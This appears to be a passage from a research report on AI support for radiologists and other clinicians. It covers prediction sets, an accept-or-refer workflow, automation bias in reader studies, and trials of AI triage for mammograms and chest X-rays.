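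Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options can stop doctors from looking for others. They cite psychological research on fault trees, diagrams that branch into the possible causes of a problem. People tend not to notice when a branch is missing, and a longer list may strengthen the illusion that it is complete. A doctor who follows one line of reasoning and finds a flaw in it may be freer to think of alternatives than one who is given a list.

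The radiologists did not seem to notice these differences. All three groups found the AI's advice about equally helpful. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier work by McDuff and colleagues, in which doctors who saw a language model's list of diagnoses sometimes did worse than the model alone. In the new experiment, the model alone did better than every group of radiologists.

### Doubts about the comparison

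The advantage of step-by-step reasoning came partly from better advice. GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, but when it gave a list, the first diagnosis was right in 13. Step-by-step reasoning still did better than the other two formats after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct.

They also looked separately at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. In these cases, radiologists were right 95.8% of the time with the list, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with a single diagnosis and 77.6% without advice. The percentages imply only eight such cases, and the high accuracy suggests that GPT-4 was right in nearly all of them. The list therefore seems to have worked well when the AI's first choice was correct. Its disadvantage came from the other cases, where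 the advice was wrong more often.

The figures for wrong advice come from few cases. The single diagnosis was wrong in five, the first item on the list in seven and the step-by-step diagnosis in four. Since these were not all the same cases, some of the difference between formats may reflect how plausible each wrong diagnosis was. A radiologist who gave the AI's wrong answer might also have reached it without help, especially if the images were misleading. A stronger test would present the same wrong diagnosis in every format, with different radiologists seeing each one.

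In another analysis, which adjusted for how long the radiologists took and for the length of the advice and their answers, the list group was 4.8 percentage points below the group without advice, a statistically significant difference. This is weak evidence that lists do harm, because the advice can change how long radiologists take and how much they write, and adjusting for such effects can distort the comparison.

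The experiment used a version of GPT-4 dated February 2024, almost two years before the radiologists took part. Spitzer and colleagues think lists may suit more accurate models better. They also note that they studied one specialty at one point in time and did not measure harm to patients.

### How the list differs from a prediction set

GPT-4's ranked list of diagnoses had no coverage guarantee. The model did not calculate explicit probabilities for the diagnoses, and nobody used labelled cases to decide how many to include. The list contained the right diagnosis in 80% of the 20 cases, but the method was not designed to achieve that rate.

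Unlike a prediction set, which varies in length, the list also had five diagnoses for every patient, whether the case was easy or hard. The accept-or-refer rule would therefore have sent everyone to a radiologist.

In this experiment, the right answer was first on the list of five diagnoses in 13 cases, second in three and missing in four. A list of two would have contained it just as often and given radiologists fewer wrong answers to consider. Radiologists might do better with sets of varying length, as volunteers did in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues.

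The radiologists and GPT-4 could name any disease, so a hospital that wanted a conformal version of GPT-4's list would have to define the possible diagnoses, get a usable score for each one and collect enough cases with known answers to calibrate the threshold.

Cardiologists did better with sets than with single labels for ECGs, while radiologists did no better with five diagnoses than with one for scans. These results do not directly contradict each other, because the advice, tasks and comparisons differed. A possible explanation is that a short, relevant set helps but a long list makes a wrong suggestion harder to reject. Nobody has tested this by giving the same clinicians both kinds of list.

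Both experiments found benefits from written explanations, so a prediction set might work better with reasons for and against each diagnosis. But explanations can make bad advice more persuasive. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and people without clinical training looked at images of skin. In some situations, adding explanations to the AI's recommendation did more harm than good.

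### Evidence for opposing diagnoses

When there are only two possible diagnoses, listing both doesn't tell a clinician which is more likely. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, tested a way to make such a pair more useful. Their "Judicial AI" presents evidence for opposing diagnoses and leaves the decision to the doctor.

Sixteen spine surgeons and radiologists looked for broken vertebrae in 18 X-rays chosen for being especially difficult. They first decided alone, then saw activation maps for each of the opposing diagnoses. These maps highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model. The AI did not recommend either diagnosis.

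Experienced doctors became significantly more accurate on complex cases (p = 0.045), and Cabitza and colleagues report an overall accuracy increase of 0.24. Confidence also rose, particularly in complex cases. Less experienced doctors benefited less, perhaps because comparing two maps took too much mental effort. In the ECG experiment, by contrast, cardiologists with less than ten years' experience gained the most from sets. A set of ECG diagnoses may remind a junior doctor of conditions to consider, while activation maps require the doctor to judge unfamiliar evidence. But the X-ray experiment had only 16 people, so the difference could also be chance.

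Every doctor saw the maps on a second look at the same X-ray, so some of the improvement may have come from looking again. A group that took a second look without the maps would have helped separate the two effects. The experiment was exploratory, and a p-value so close to the usual limit of 0.05 is weak evidence for a result in one subgroup.

The timing of the advice may also matter. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic support in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. Asking doctors to decide first, however, lets them form their own opinion. A hospital using prediction sets would have to decide whether clinicians see the set when they open a referred case or only after they record a first diagnosis.

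### What clinicians say they want

In *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) interviewed four clinicians from a large hospital system about how AI could fit into their work. The clinicians were a neuroradiologist, a radiologist, a neurologist and a clinical fellow, with between 5 and 20 years' experience of medical imaging.

The radiologist did not want exact probabilities ("Don't overwhelm the radiologist with 83% or 87%") and suggested categories such as "highly confident", "cautionary" and "uncertain" instead. The neuroradiologist and the neurologist thought that, in some situations, the software should not show low-confidence predictions at all. This could rule out showing the prediction sets for referred cases, where the model is least certain.

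Lu and colleagues identified two uses for prediction sets from the interviews. One is to rule out a dangerous condition. When a patient may have had a stroke, doctors use a CT scan to check for bleeding before giving a clot-dissolving drug, which would make bleeding worse. An AI for this task must miss as few bleeds as possible, even if it raises more false alarms. Class-wise calibration could set a stricter error level for bleeding, but more patients without a bleed would then get both labels and might have to wait for a radiologist before treatment.

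The other use is sorting patients in an emergency department. A clinician explained that doctors want to discharge healthy patients quickly but sometimes have to wait for a radiologist's answer. If an algorithm found that three of a doctor's 20 patients were very unlikely to have an abnormality, the doctor might feel comfortable discharging those three after taking a look. From this example, Lu and colleagues developed the idea of using prediction sets to "rule in" critical conditions, so that patients who may have one get attention sooner.

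The emergency department example is close to the accept-or-refer rule, but the AI would replace the wait for a radiologist, not the emergency doctor's own check. The clinicians' comments don't show that they would prefer a list of diagnoses to another display. The researchers, not the clinicians, made the connection to conformal prediction, and four interviews cannot show how common these views are.

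Lu and colleagues then tested both uses on photographs of 114 skin conditions, 11 of them malignant. At an error level of 10%, the prediction sets usually included the true diagnosis when a patient had a malignant condition. But for patients with other conditions, the sets still included at least one malignant diagnosis in about four out of five cases or more, so they would have been little help in ruling cancer out.

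The clinical fellow wanted dashboards showing whether the AI worked equally well for patients of different ages and races. Lu and colleagues tried separate thresholds for different skin types. With one method they tested, this reduced the average gap in coverage only from 2.6 to 2.4 percentage points, while the average gap in set size grew from 3.5 labels to 9.7. A dashboard that displayed only coverage would not show this increase in the number of diagnoses doctors have to consider for some groups.

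### The untested workflow

No published experiment with clinicians appears to have tested the full accept-or-refer workflow. Such a test would compare the workflow with ordinary practice, counting errors in both accepted and referred cases and measuring the time clinicians spent. In the experiments described here, clinicians judged every case, so the results cannot show how much work the workflow would save or how many errors in accepted cases would go unnoticed.

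The experiments also used too few cases to test the part of the workflow that the AI would handle alone. Difficult cases are useful for studying advice because doctors make enough mistakes on them for an improvement to show. The cases the AI accepts should mostly be easy, so there would be few errors to count. Suppose clinicians reading everything make errors in 2% of cases and the accept-or-refer workflow raises this to 3%. A trial would need about 3,800 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if each clinician judged many cases, because one person's errors tend to be related.

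Researchers also do not yet know how clinicians use sets from a working conformal predictor. Hullman and colleagues noted in 2025 that it was still unclear how such sets affect human decisions compared with other displays. The ECG experiment, for example, does not show whether clinicians would do better with calibrated probabilities. Researchers also need to test whether clinicians, like the volunteers, do better when they have to choose from the set.

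Referral itself could change a clinician's judgement. A doctor who knows the AI was uncertain might examine the patient more carefully, or might start to expect disease in every referred case. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same cases and prediction sets but telling only one group why the cases were referred. In pathology, Hagos and colleagues did not test whether seeing a prediction set would have changed the experts' answers.

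## Over-reliance on accepted answers and on suggested sets

Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, which can happen in three ways in the accept-or-refer workflow. The rule may accept a wrong singleton that nobody then checks. If the hospital asks clinicians to approve singletons, they may approve a wrong one because the system has marked it as certain. And if a referred patient's set lacks the true diagnosis, the clinician may consider only the diagnoses in the set.

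When an error goes unchecked, no clinician has made a mistake, because the hospital decided in advance to rely on the AI. The number of such errors depends on the singleton error rate. In the Stockholm biopsy tests, this rate was very low for detecting prostate cancer but possibly more than a third for grading it.

An incomplete list can mislead a clinician only when there are three or more possible diagnoses, and the coverage target limits how often this happens.

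### Wrong advice in reader studies

Some of the largest effects of wrong advice come from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked radiologists to rate images on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the researchers said was from an AI system. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, 27 radiologists took part and the test used 50 mammograms. Inexperienced readers gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

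Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, studied false alarms. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 brain scans. They read every scan once with commercial AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. On half the scans, the AI marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm. Without AI, the three least experienced readers rated these sites as certainly clear in 19 of 30 readings. With AI, they did so in 7 of 30, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. The three most experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as certainly clear both with and without AI.

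In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents read 15 written breast-imaging cases that ChatGPT had invented and two radiologists had checked. Each case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, which was deliberately wrong for half the readings. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, 77.3% of the time with a right estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. For the cancers alone, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The wrong estimates had almost no effect on more advanced residents, who had all completed a breast-imaging rotation.

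In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians the records of four children each. For two of the four, software underlined behaviours typical of autism and suggested whether the child had it. Trainees diagnosed 68.75% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and none when it was wrong.

The table compares the least and most experienced readers in each study:

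| Study | Measure | Comparison | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct ratings | Right advice, then wrong advice | 80%, 20% | 82%, 46% |
| Kim and colleagues | Harmless sites rated certainly clear | No AI, then false alarm | 63%, 23% | 63%, 63% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Correct next steps | Right advice, then wrong advice | 77%, 45% | 91%, 89% |
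| Leroy and colleagues | Correct decisions | Right advice, then wrong advice | 69%, 0% | 56%, 67% |

Experience reduced the effect of wrong advice in all four studies, but the very experienced mammography readers were still wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

Three of the four comparisons overstate the harm of wrong advice because they compare performance after wrong advice with performance after right advice, which also includes the benefit of right advice. For example, if inexperienced mammography readers would have been right 50% of the time alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points, and right suggestions raised it by 30, which accounts for half the gap. The aneurysm study avoids this problem by comparing each false alarm with an unaided reading of the same site.

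The autism figures are based on very few decisions. The reported percentages imply that trainees saw a wrong suggestion only four times and fully trained clinicians six times. The trainees might have misjudged those four cases even without the software. Clinicians were highly confident whether the suggestion was right or wrong, so their confidence would not have helped anyone spot the wrong ones.

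Wrong advice was also far more common in these experiments than it should be in practice, so they don't show whether the AI does more harm than good. Although the software in the aneurysm study misled readers, it also helped the least experienced ones, who found 69% of the true aneurysms without it and all of them with it.

For the workflow, a missed disease is the more worrying AI error. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment that tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI missed a cancer, the radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) dropped from 71% to 39%. They also spent less time looking at the images and fixed their gaze on the cancer less often. They may therefore have failed to see some of the cancers, without consciously deciding to trust the AI.

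### From single suggestions to prediction sets

All of these studies tested a single rating, mark, risk estimate or diagnosis. None used conformal prediction sets, so applying their results to the workflow is partly conjecture.

The inference is strongest for a clinician who approves singletons, because a singleton is a single suggestion too. Suppose clinicians review 1,000 singletons, of which 50 are wrong. They would catch 23 of the 50 if they resisted wrong labels as often as the very experienced mammography readers did, and 10 if they resisted them as often as the inexperienced readers. Reviewers can also replace correct labels with wrong ones, since both groups departed from a correct suggestion about a fifth of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because BI-RADS has several grades and leaves more room for disagreement than a yes-or-no diagnosis.

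Real singletons could be more or less dangerous than the suggestions in the experiments. The researchers could attach a wrong suggestion to any case, whereas a wrong singleton comes from a case in which the model gave the wrong label a much higher probability than the others. Such a case may mislead the clinician too, or it may be an odd image that a person would recognise at once. Wrong singletons should also be rare, and a clinician who has approved hundreds of correct ones may stop looking closely.

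Marking a label as certain could make this worse. In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025), people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The participants were not diagnosing patients, but the finding suggests that a clinician's approval may add least when the AI is most confident.

Only indirect evidence supports the idea that an incomplete set narrows a clinician's search. Volunteers in the D-CP experiment nearly always chose a wrong label from the set when it lacked the right one, and radiologists who saw five diagnoses from GPT-4 often repeated a wrong first suggestion. But GPT-4's list was not a conformal set, and the volunteers had no patient to examine. A doctor who knows the patient's history might notice that the set lacks a likely diagnosis.

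### Whether to show the AI's output on referred cases

A hospital could refer a patient without showing the clinician the prediction set. The best evidence on whether to do this comes from an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays. Sometimes they saw only the image, and sometimes they also had the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history or both. The researchers compared their answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

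In one study, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, but made radiologists less accurate when it gave a mid-range probability. An accept-or-refer rule sends clinicians these uncertain cases. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' accuracy.

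Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it and their own judgement were based largely on the same image.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist puts one patient's probability at 30% because of a faint shadow. The AI gives 40% because of the same shadow. If the AI's prediction adds no new information, the radiologist should stay at 30%. Someone who gave the prediction full weight as independent evidence would multiply the odds by six and arrive at 72%. With the weights that the researchers estimated (0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologist's own view), the radiologist would arrive at about 43%, so even a small weight on the AI's prediction can move a radiologist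 in the wrong direction.

This may explain how a radiologist can underuse good advice in general and still follow bad advice in a particular case. Perfectly combining the radiologists' judgements with the AI's would have been more accurate than using the AI alone, so the advice contained useful information that the radiologists didn't use.

The researchers then calculated who should read each X-ray, based on the AI's prediction. If a missed diagnosis was harmful enough, the best policy for airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) involved a radiologist in 51% of cases, in most of them without the AI's prediction. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have argued for such a division of work in a commentary, described in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

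A reanalysis from November 2026 supports dividing the cases, but its evidence on hiding the AI's output is less clear. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) used part of the same data, with 159 radiologists and 324 X-rays. They trained a model to assign each X-ray to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI, and tested it on 65 of the X-rays. The score is 1 minus the average distance between the reported probability and the experts' verdict, so higher is better.

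When radiologists' time was assigned no cost, choosing a policy case by case scored 0.795 for airspace opacity. The best single policy, showing every radiologist the AI's prediction, scored 0.771, and the AI alone scored 0.697. For abnormalities of the heart and central chest, choosing case by case scored 0.768 and the best single policy 0.743. But the AI alone also scored 0.768 on these abnormalities, so involving radiologists in 79% of the cases did not improve the score. The best division of work may thus depend more on the disease than on any general rule, although 65 X-rays are few to judge by.

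In the fact-checking experiment, the best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction. Showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automation. If this also holds in medicine, a hospital that automates the confident cases would lose little by withholding the AI's output on the cases referred to clinicians.

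None of these experiments displayed a prediction set, which gives less detail than a probability. Hiding the set may make little difference when only two diagnoses are possible, because a clinician who knows the rule can infer from the referral that the AI could not decide. The set tells the clinician more when there are many possible diagnoses, which could help or harm the decision. The ECG experiment with cardiologists does not resolve this, because it had no group without advice. On present evidence, the safer default is to let clinicians record their own diagnosis before they see the set.

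### Remedies for over-reliance

Random audits can reveal errors that nobody would otherwise see. A clinician rereads a random sample of the accepted cases, and the hospital counts the wrong labels. Unlike the formula for the singleton error rate, this count remains valid after a change of scanner or patients, provided the sample is recent. If an audit of 300 cases finds no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. The auditor should not see the AI's label first, given how the mammography readers responded to wrong ratings.

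Audits are much worse at finding rare but serious errors. If one in 1,000 cases accepted as "benign" is actually a cancer, an audit of 300 such cases has a 74% chance of finding no cancers. The hospital could oversample the cases closest to the cut-off, but errors the model made with high confidence would still be hard to find. The reader studies did not test audits, so the argument for them is statistical.

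An independent first reading gives clinicians their own judgement to compare with the AI's. In the aneurysm study, readers saw five examples in which the AI was right, then had to look at its marks before reading the scans themselves. Both probably encouraged them to trust the AI. But the study had no group that read the scans first, so it could not measure how much the order mattered.

In one of the chest X-ray experiment's three designs, 35 radiologists assessed the cases without AI before assessing them with it. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order of the readings affected diagnostic quality, which gives some reason to doubt that reading without AI first helps. A first reading would also take time. Readers in the aneurysm study averaged 136 seconds per scan with AI instead of 179 without it, and some of that saving would disappear if they had to read the scan alone first.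 Clinicians have to read the images in referred cases anyway, but a full first reading of accepted cases would cancel the time the workflow is supposed to save.

A completed Oxford study may provide better evidence, but its trial registry entry contains no results yet. The entry, ISRCTN's *Evaluating how artificial intelligence affects clinicians’ decisions when interpreting wrist X-rays* (2026), describes 28 clinicians who first looked for fractures on their own and then saw the AI's answer. For some cases they saw only a suggested diagnosis, and for others a short report that included the AI's confidence and the image quality. The results could show how often clinicians abandon a correct first answer after wrong advice.

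Another proposal is to tell clinicians how reliable the AI has been on similar past cases. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Predictions* with 272 people recruited online, who guessed whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone. The others saw the AI's prediction, either by itself or with the AI's overall accuracy (80%), its confidence in that prediction, or its accuracy for similar individuals. The researchers calculated the last figure by training a decision tree to group the individuals by whether the AI tended to be right or wrong about them.

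| Information shown | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. Showing accuracy for similar people was no better than showing plain confidence, which is simpler to provide. Stating the overall accuracy did little, so telling clinicians that 2% of all singletons are wrong might not help them much either.

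Showing people the AI's confidence or its accuracy on similar cases helped only when that information was right. When the AI was wrong and the display showed low reliability, the odds that people followed the AI were 39% lower with confidence and 45% lower with similar-case accuracy than with the prediction alone. When the display instead showed high reliability for a wrong prediction, the odds were 2.8 times as high with confidence and 1.9 times as high with similar-case accuracy. The difference between the two displays was not statistically significant.

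*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later article that applies this experiment to doctors, describes the similar-case figure as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original results don't support that description, because in those cases people followed the AI more often with the figure than with no reliability figure. This matters for singletons, since a wrong singleton is usually a case in which the AI was wrong and confident. A reliability figure would help only if its source could detect what the model had missed.

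Thomas Dratsch, who led the mammography study, suggested other measures in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, including showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reaches its results and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Accountability could backfire, though, since two readers in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up the AI's findings for legal reasons, even when they doubted them.

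Training doctors in AI has had mixed results so far. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which wrong advice misled even doctors who had received such training, though they may still have done better than doctors without it. Clinical training looks more protective. In the breast-imaging simulation, advanced residents had 91% lower odds of adopting a wrong suggestion than early-stage residents. But the advanced residents also had more years of experience, so the study cannot show that a particular course would have the same effect.

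### Lost practice and distorted base rates

The workflow could also make clinicians less able to work without the AI. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study that measured how often doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The detection rate was 28.4% before their clinics introduced AI for routine use and 22.4% afterwards. Randomized trials have found that detection improves while the AI is in use. In one trial, it rose from 40.4% to 54.8%.

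The fall in unaided detection is concerning but does not prove that the doctors lost skill. The study compared two periods, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. The doctors had become used to software that pointed out growths during the procedure, whereas under an accept-or-refer rule, clinicians would stop seeing the easy cases and continue to practise on the hard ones. They might become better at difficult diagnoses and worse at recognising the normal range of healthy variation. The colonoscopy study cannot show which effect would be larger.

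Seeing only referred cases could also distort a clinician's sense of how common a disease is. Suppose 10% of all patients have the disease but 30% of referred patients do, and a certain sign triples the odds of disease. For a patient chosen at random from all patients, the sign raises the probability to 25%. A clinician used to referred cases would estimate 56% and might order an unnecessary biopsy. This error would matter most when the AI was out of service and the clinician had to read every case.

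The opposite distortion is also possible. In the Stockholm test, cancer was less common among the referred biopsies than among all biopsies, so a pathologist who read only referred biopsies might become too slow to suspect it. Agarwal and colleagues note that dividing the work may change what radiologists expect of the cases they receive, and their calculation of the best policy does not account for this.

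Mixing some accepted cases into the clinicians' ordinary worklist, without labelling them, could provide the audit sample, keep clinicians in practice on easy cases and make it harder for them to guess why a case was there. If the AI accepted 600 of 1,000 cases, sending one in ten of those to clinicians would add 60 readings to the 400 referrals, or 15% more work. But the worklist would still contain a larger share of hard cases than the full population, so clinicians would need to know the true base rates.

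Trainees may need more ordinary cases than that. They were the most vulnerable to wrong advice in all four reader studies, and they learn what healthy tissue looks like by seeing a lot of it. A workflow that removed most easy cases could slow the training that seems to protect doctors from following the AI's mistakes.

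## Hospital practice and the rules on unreviewed AI decisions

No hospital appears to use conformal prediction to route patients, either in routine care or in a prospective trial. Published projects end with tests on stored data or with demonstration software. For example, *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* covers patients with advanced lung cancer and stops at a prototype interface. For a patient with an ambiguous prediction set, it recommends closer monitoring or more biomarker tests instead of a change in treatment.

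Hospitals and screening programmes have gone further with simpler methods than with conformal prediction. They use a cut-off on an AI's risk score to assign fewer readers to easy cases, and some products are permitted to report normal scans without a reader.

### Mammograms with one reader or none

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The software, Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first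 Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

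| Measure | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44.2%, and screening found more cancers. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the evidence on interval cancers is weaker than AusDoc's headline suggests. The trial was designed to test whether AI raised the rate by more than 20%, and it showed that AI did not.

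A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial tested reduced human review rather than none. Its results also cannot separate the effect of the routing from that of the marks on the images.

A Spanish trial came closer to the accept-or-refer rule. As OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes, Elías-Cabot and colleagues applied two strategies to the same exams from 31,301 women in Córdoba. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every exam without AI. With AI, exams with a Transpara score of 1 to 7 counted as normal without a human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

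The AI strategy left 19,917 exams unread and reduced the number of readings by 63.6%. It found 228 cancers and recalled 5.5% of women, compared with 198 cancers and 4.8% of women for the standard strategy. The increase in recalls was larger than the trial's criterion allowed.

Eleven of the 19,917 unread exams showed cancers that the standard readers found, an error rate of 0.06%, or about one in 1,800. A random selection of the same size would have included about 160 of the 252 known cancers, so the AI's scores were clearly informative. But the 11 were still 4.4% of the known cancers. Nine of them were in tomosynthesis exams, which combine X-rays from several angles into a layered picture.

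The standard readers also found 13 cancers that the AI strategy missed in exams it had referred to radiologists. The strategy therefore missed more cancers in referred exams than in accepted ones.

Elías-Cabot and colleagues could count the 11 errors only because radiologists read every exam for the standard strategy. In routine use, no radiologist would have read those exams. The count also leaves out cancers that both strategies missed, because the strategies' interval cancers cannot be compared when every woman receives both.

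Neither trial set its cut-off to guarantee an error rate. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, lists similar choices in other mammography studies. One study picked a score that would exclude about half the exams from reading, and another used a value fixed in advance on an outside dataset. A hospital that works this way chooses its workload and then finds out the error rate, whereas conformal triage would let it choose the error rate first.

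Products that leave normal mammograms unread by radiologists are now reaching the market. Vara (2026), a screening software company, uses a method it calls "decision referral", in which the software handles the cases it classifies with high confidence and leaves the more difficult ones to a radiologist. Blake (2026) reports in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that Vara received a European certificate in September 2026 that lets the software report normal screening exams in 32 countries without direct review by a radiologist. The certificate permits the practice but does not show that any screening programme has adopted it.

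### Chest X-rays reported without a radiologist

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports normal chest X-rays on its own and leaves the rest to radiologists. In March 2022 it received its CE mark, which allows sale in Europe. *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* (Morton, 2023) describes a test on stored X-rays from 1,529 Danish patients, in which the software could have spared radiologists up to 28% of the normal X-rays. The software flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, while the radiologists' original reports had flagged 72.3%, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*.

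By these figures, about 10 of the software's 130 "normal" reports, or 8%, were wrong, although the researchers found no major mistake among them. The software cleared about 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and about 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones. The error rate is high because 72% of the X-rays in the test were abnormal. If only 20% had been abnormal, fewer than 1% of the "normal" reports would have been wrong at the same sensitivity and specificity.

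A later Danish study of 1,961 X-rays had similar results. MedImaging's *AI powered chest x ray analysis shows promise in clinical practice* reports that the AI cleared between 24.5% and 52.7% of the unremarkable X-rays while catching at least 98% of the others. The AI made fewer critical misses than the radiologists, but its mistakes were generally more severe. In a Radiological Society of North America press release, lead researcher Louis Plesner estimated that AI could have reported on its own more than 20% of all the X-rays. Plesner also called for a prospective test before widespread use.

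The largest of these studies, *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026), was a silent trial at five British hospital sites, in which the AI processed current patients' scans without affecting their care. Over 12 months, the AI classed 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal, and expert review found 31 clinically significant misses among them. The paper reports the miss rate as 0.05% of all X-rays. Among those the AI classed as normal, the rate was 0.25%.

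The table puts the four error rates on the same basis. The figures for the two Danish studies are calculated from the published percentages, using the cut-off that cleared the most X-rays:

| Study | Exams the AI would clear | What counted as an error | Errors among cleared exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Córdoba mammograms | 19,917 of 31,301 | Cancer found by standard reading | 11 (0.06%) |
| ChestLink, Denmark | About 130 of 1,529 | Any abnormality | About 10 (8%) |
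| Later Danish study | About 410 of 1,961 | Any remarkable finding | Up to 25 (6%) |
| British silent trial | 12,422 of 63,083 | Clinically significant miss | 31 (0.25%) |

Much of the variation reflects how strictly each study defined an error and how many of its patients were ill, so readers cannot use the table to rank the products.

All of these systems make a yes-or-no decision with a cut-off, as the accept-or-refer rule does when there are only two diagnoses. The results therefore support the idea that a good model can pick out cases in which a reader would rarely find anything. They don't show whether a threshold calibrated at one hospital would keep to its target error rate there. They also provide no evidence about sets of three or more diagnoses, or about whether referred patients benefit when the clinician sees the set.

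Another difference is that the systems clear only normal exams. An accept-or-refer rule for several diagnoses would also accept labels such as "pneumonia", and patients could then be treated without anyone checking the diagnosis.

### What the rule would need in a hospital

A hospital would first need calibration cases from its own patients, and for rare diseases it would need many. In Córdoba, about 8 women in 1,000 had a cancer that at least one strategy found. Class-wise calibration at 99% coverage requires at least 99 cancers, which would take about 12,300 exams to collect at that rate. Collecting 1,000 cancers, enough for fairly stable coverage, would take about 124,000 exams.

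Reliable labels also take time, because a mammogram can be confirmed as clear only after about two years without a cancer. The MASAI trial finished recruiting in December 2022 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. A calibration set with labels of that quality therefore describes patients and scanners from at least two years earlier.

Radiologists' reports are available much sooner, but they contain errors, which is why conformal triage missed one of its targets in the head CT test. Turning reports into labels adds more errors. In the British silent trial, Storey and colleagues had to exclude 412 cases because the software that read the reports had mislabelled them.

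The choice of categories also affects what a clinician can learn from a prediction set. Hagos and colleagues merged low-grade cervical lesions with a borderline category of abnormal cells, so a clinician could not tell from their prediction sets which of the two a patient had.

Once the system is running, its performance will probably decline. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, attributes such declines to new equipment, scanner software updates and changes in the patient population. It recommends re-evaluating every AI model at least once a year, and suggests that hospitals record the normal characteristics of their scans and patients so that a change can trigger an earlier check.

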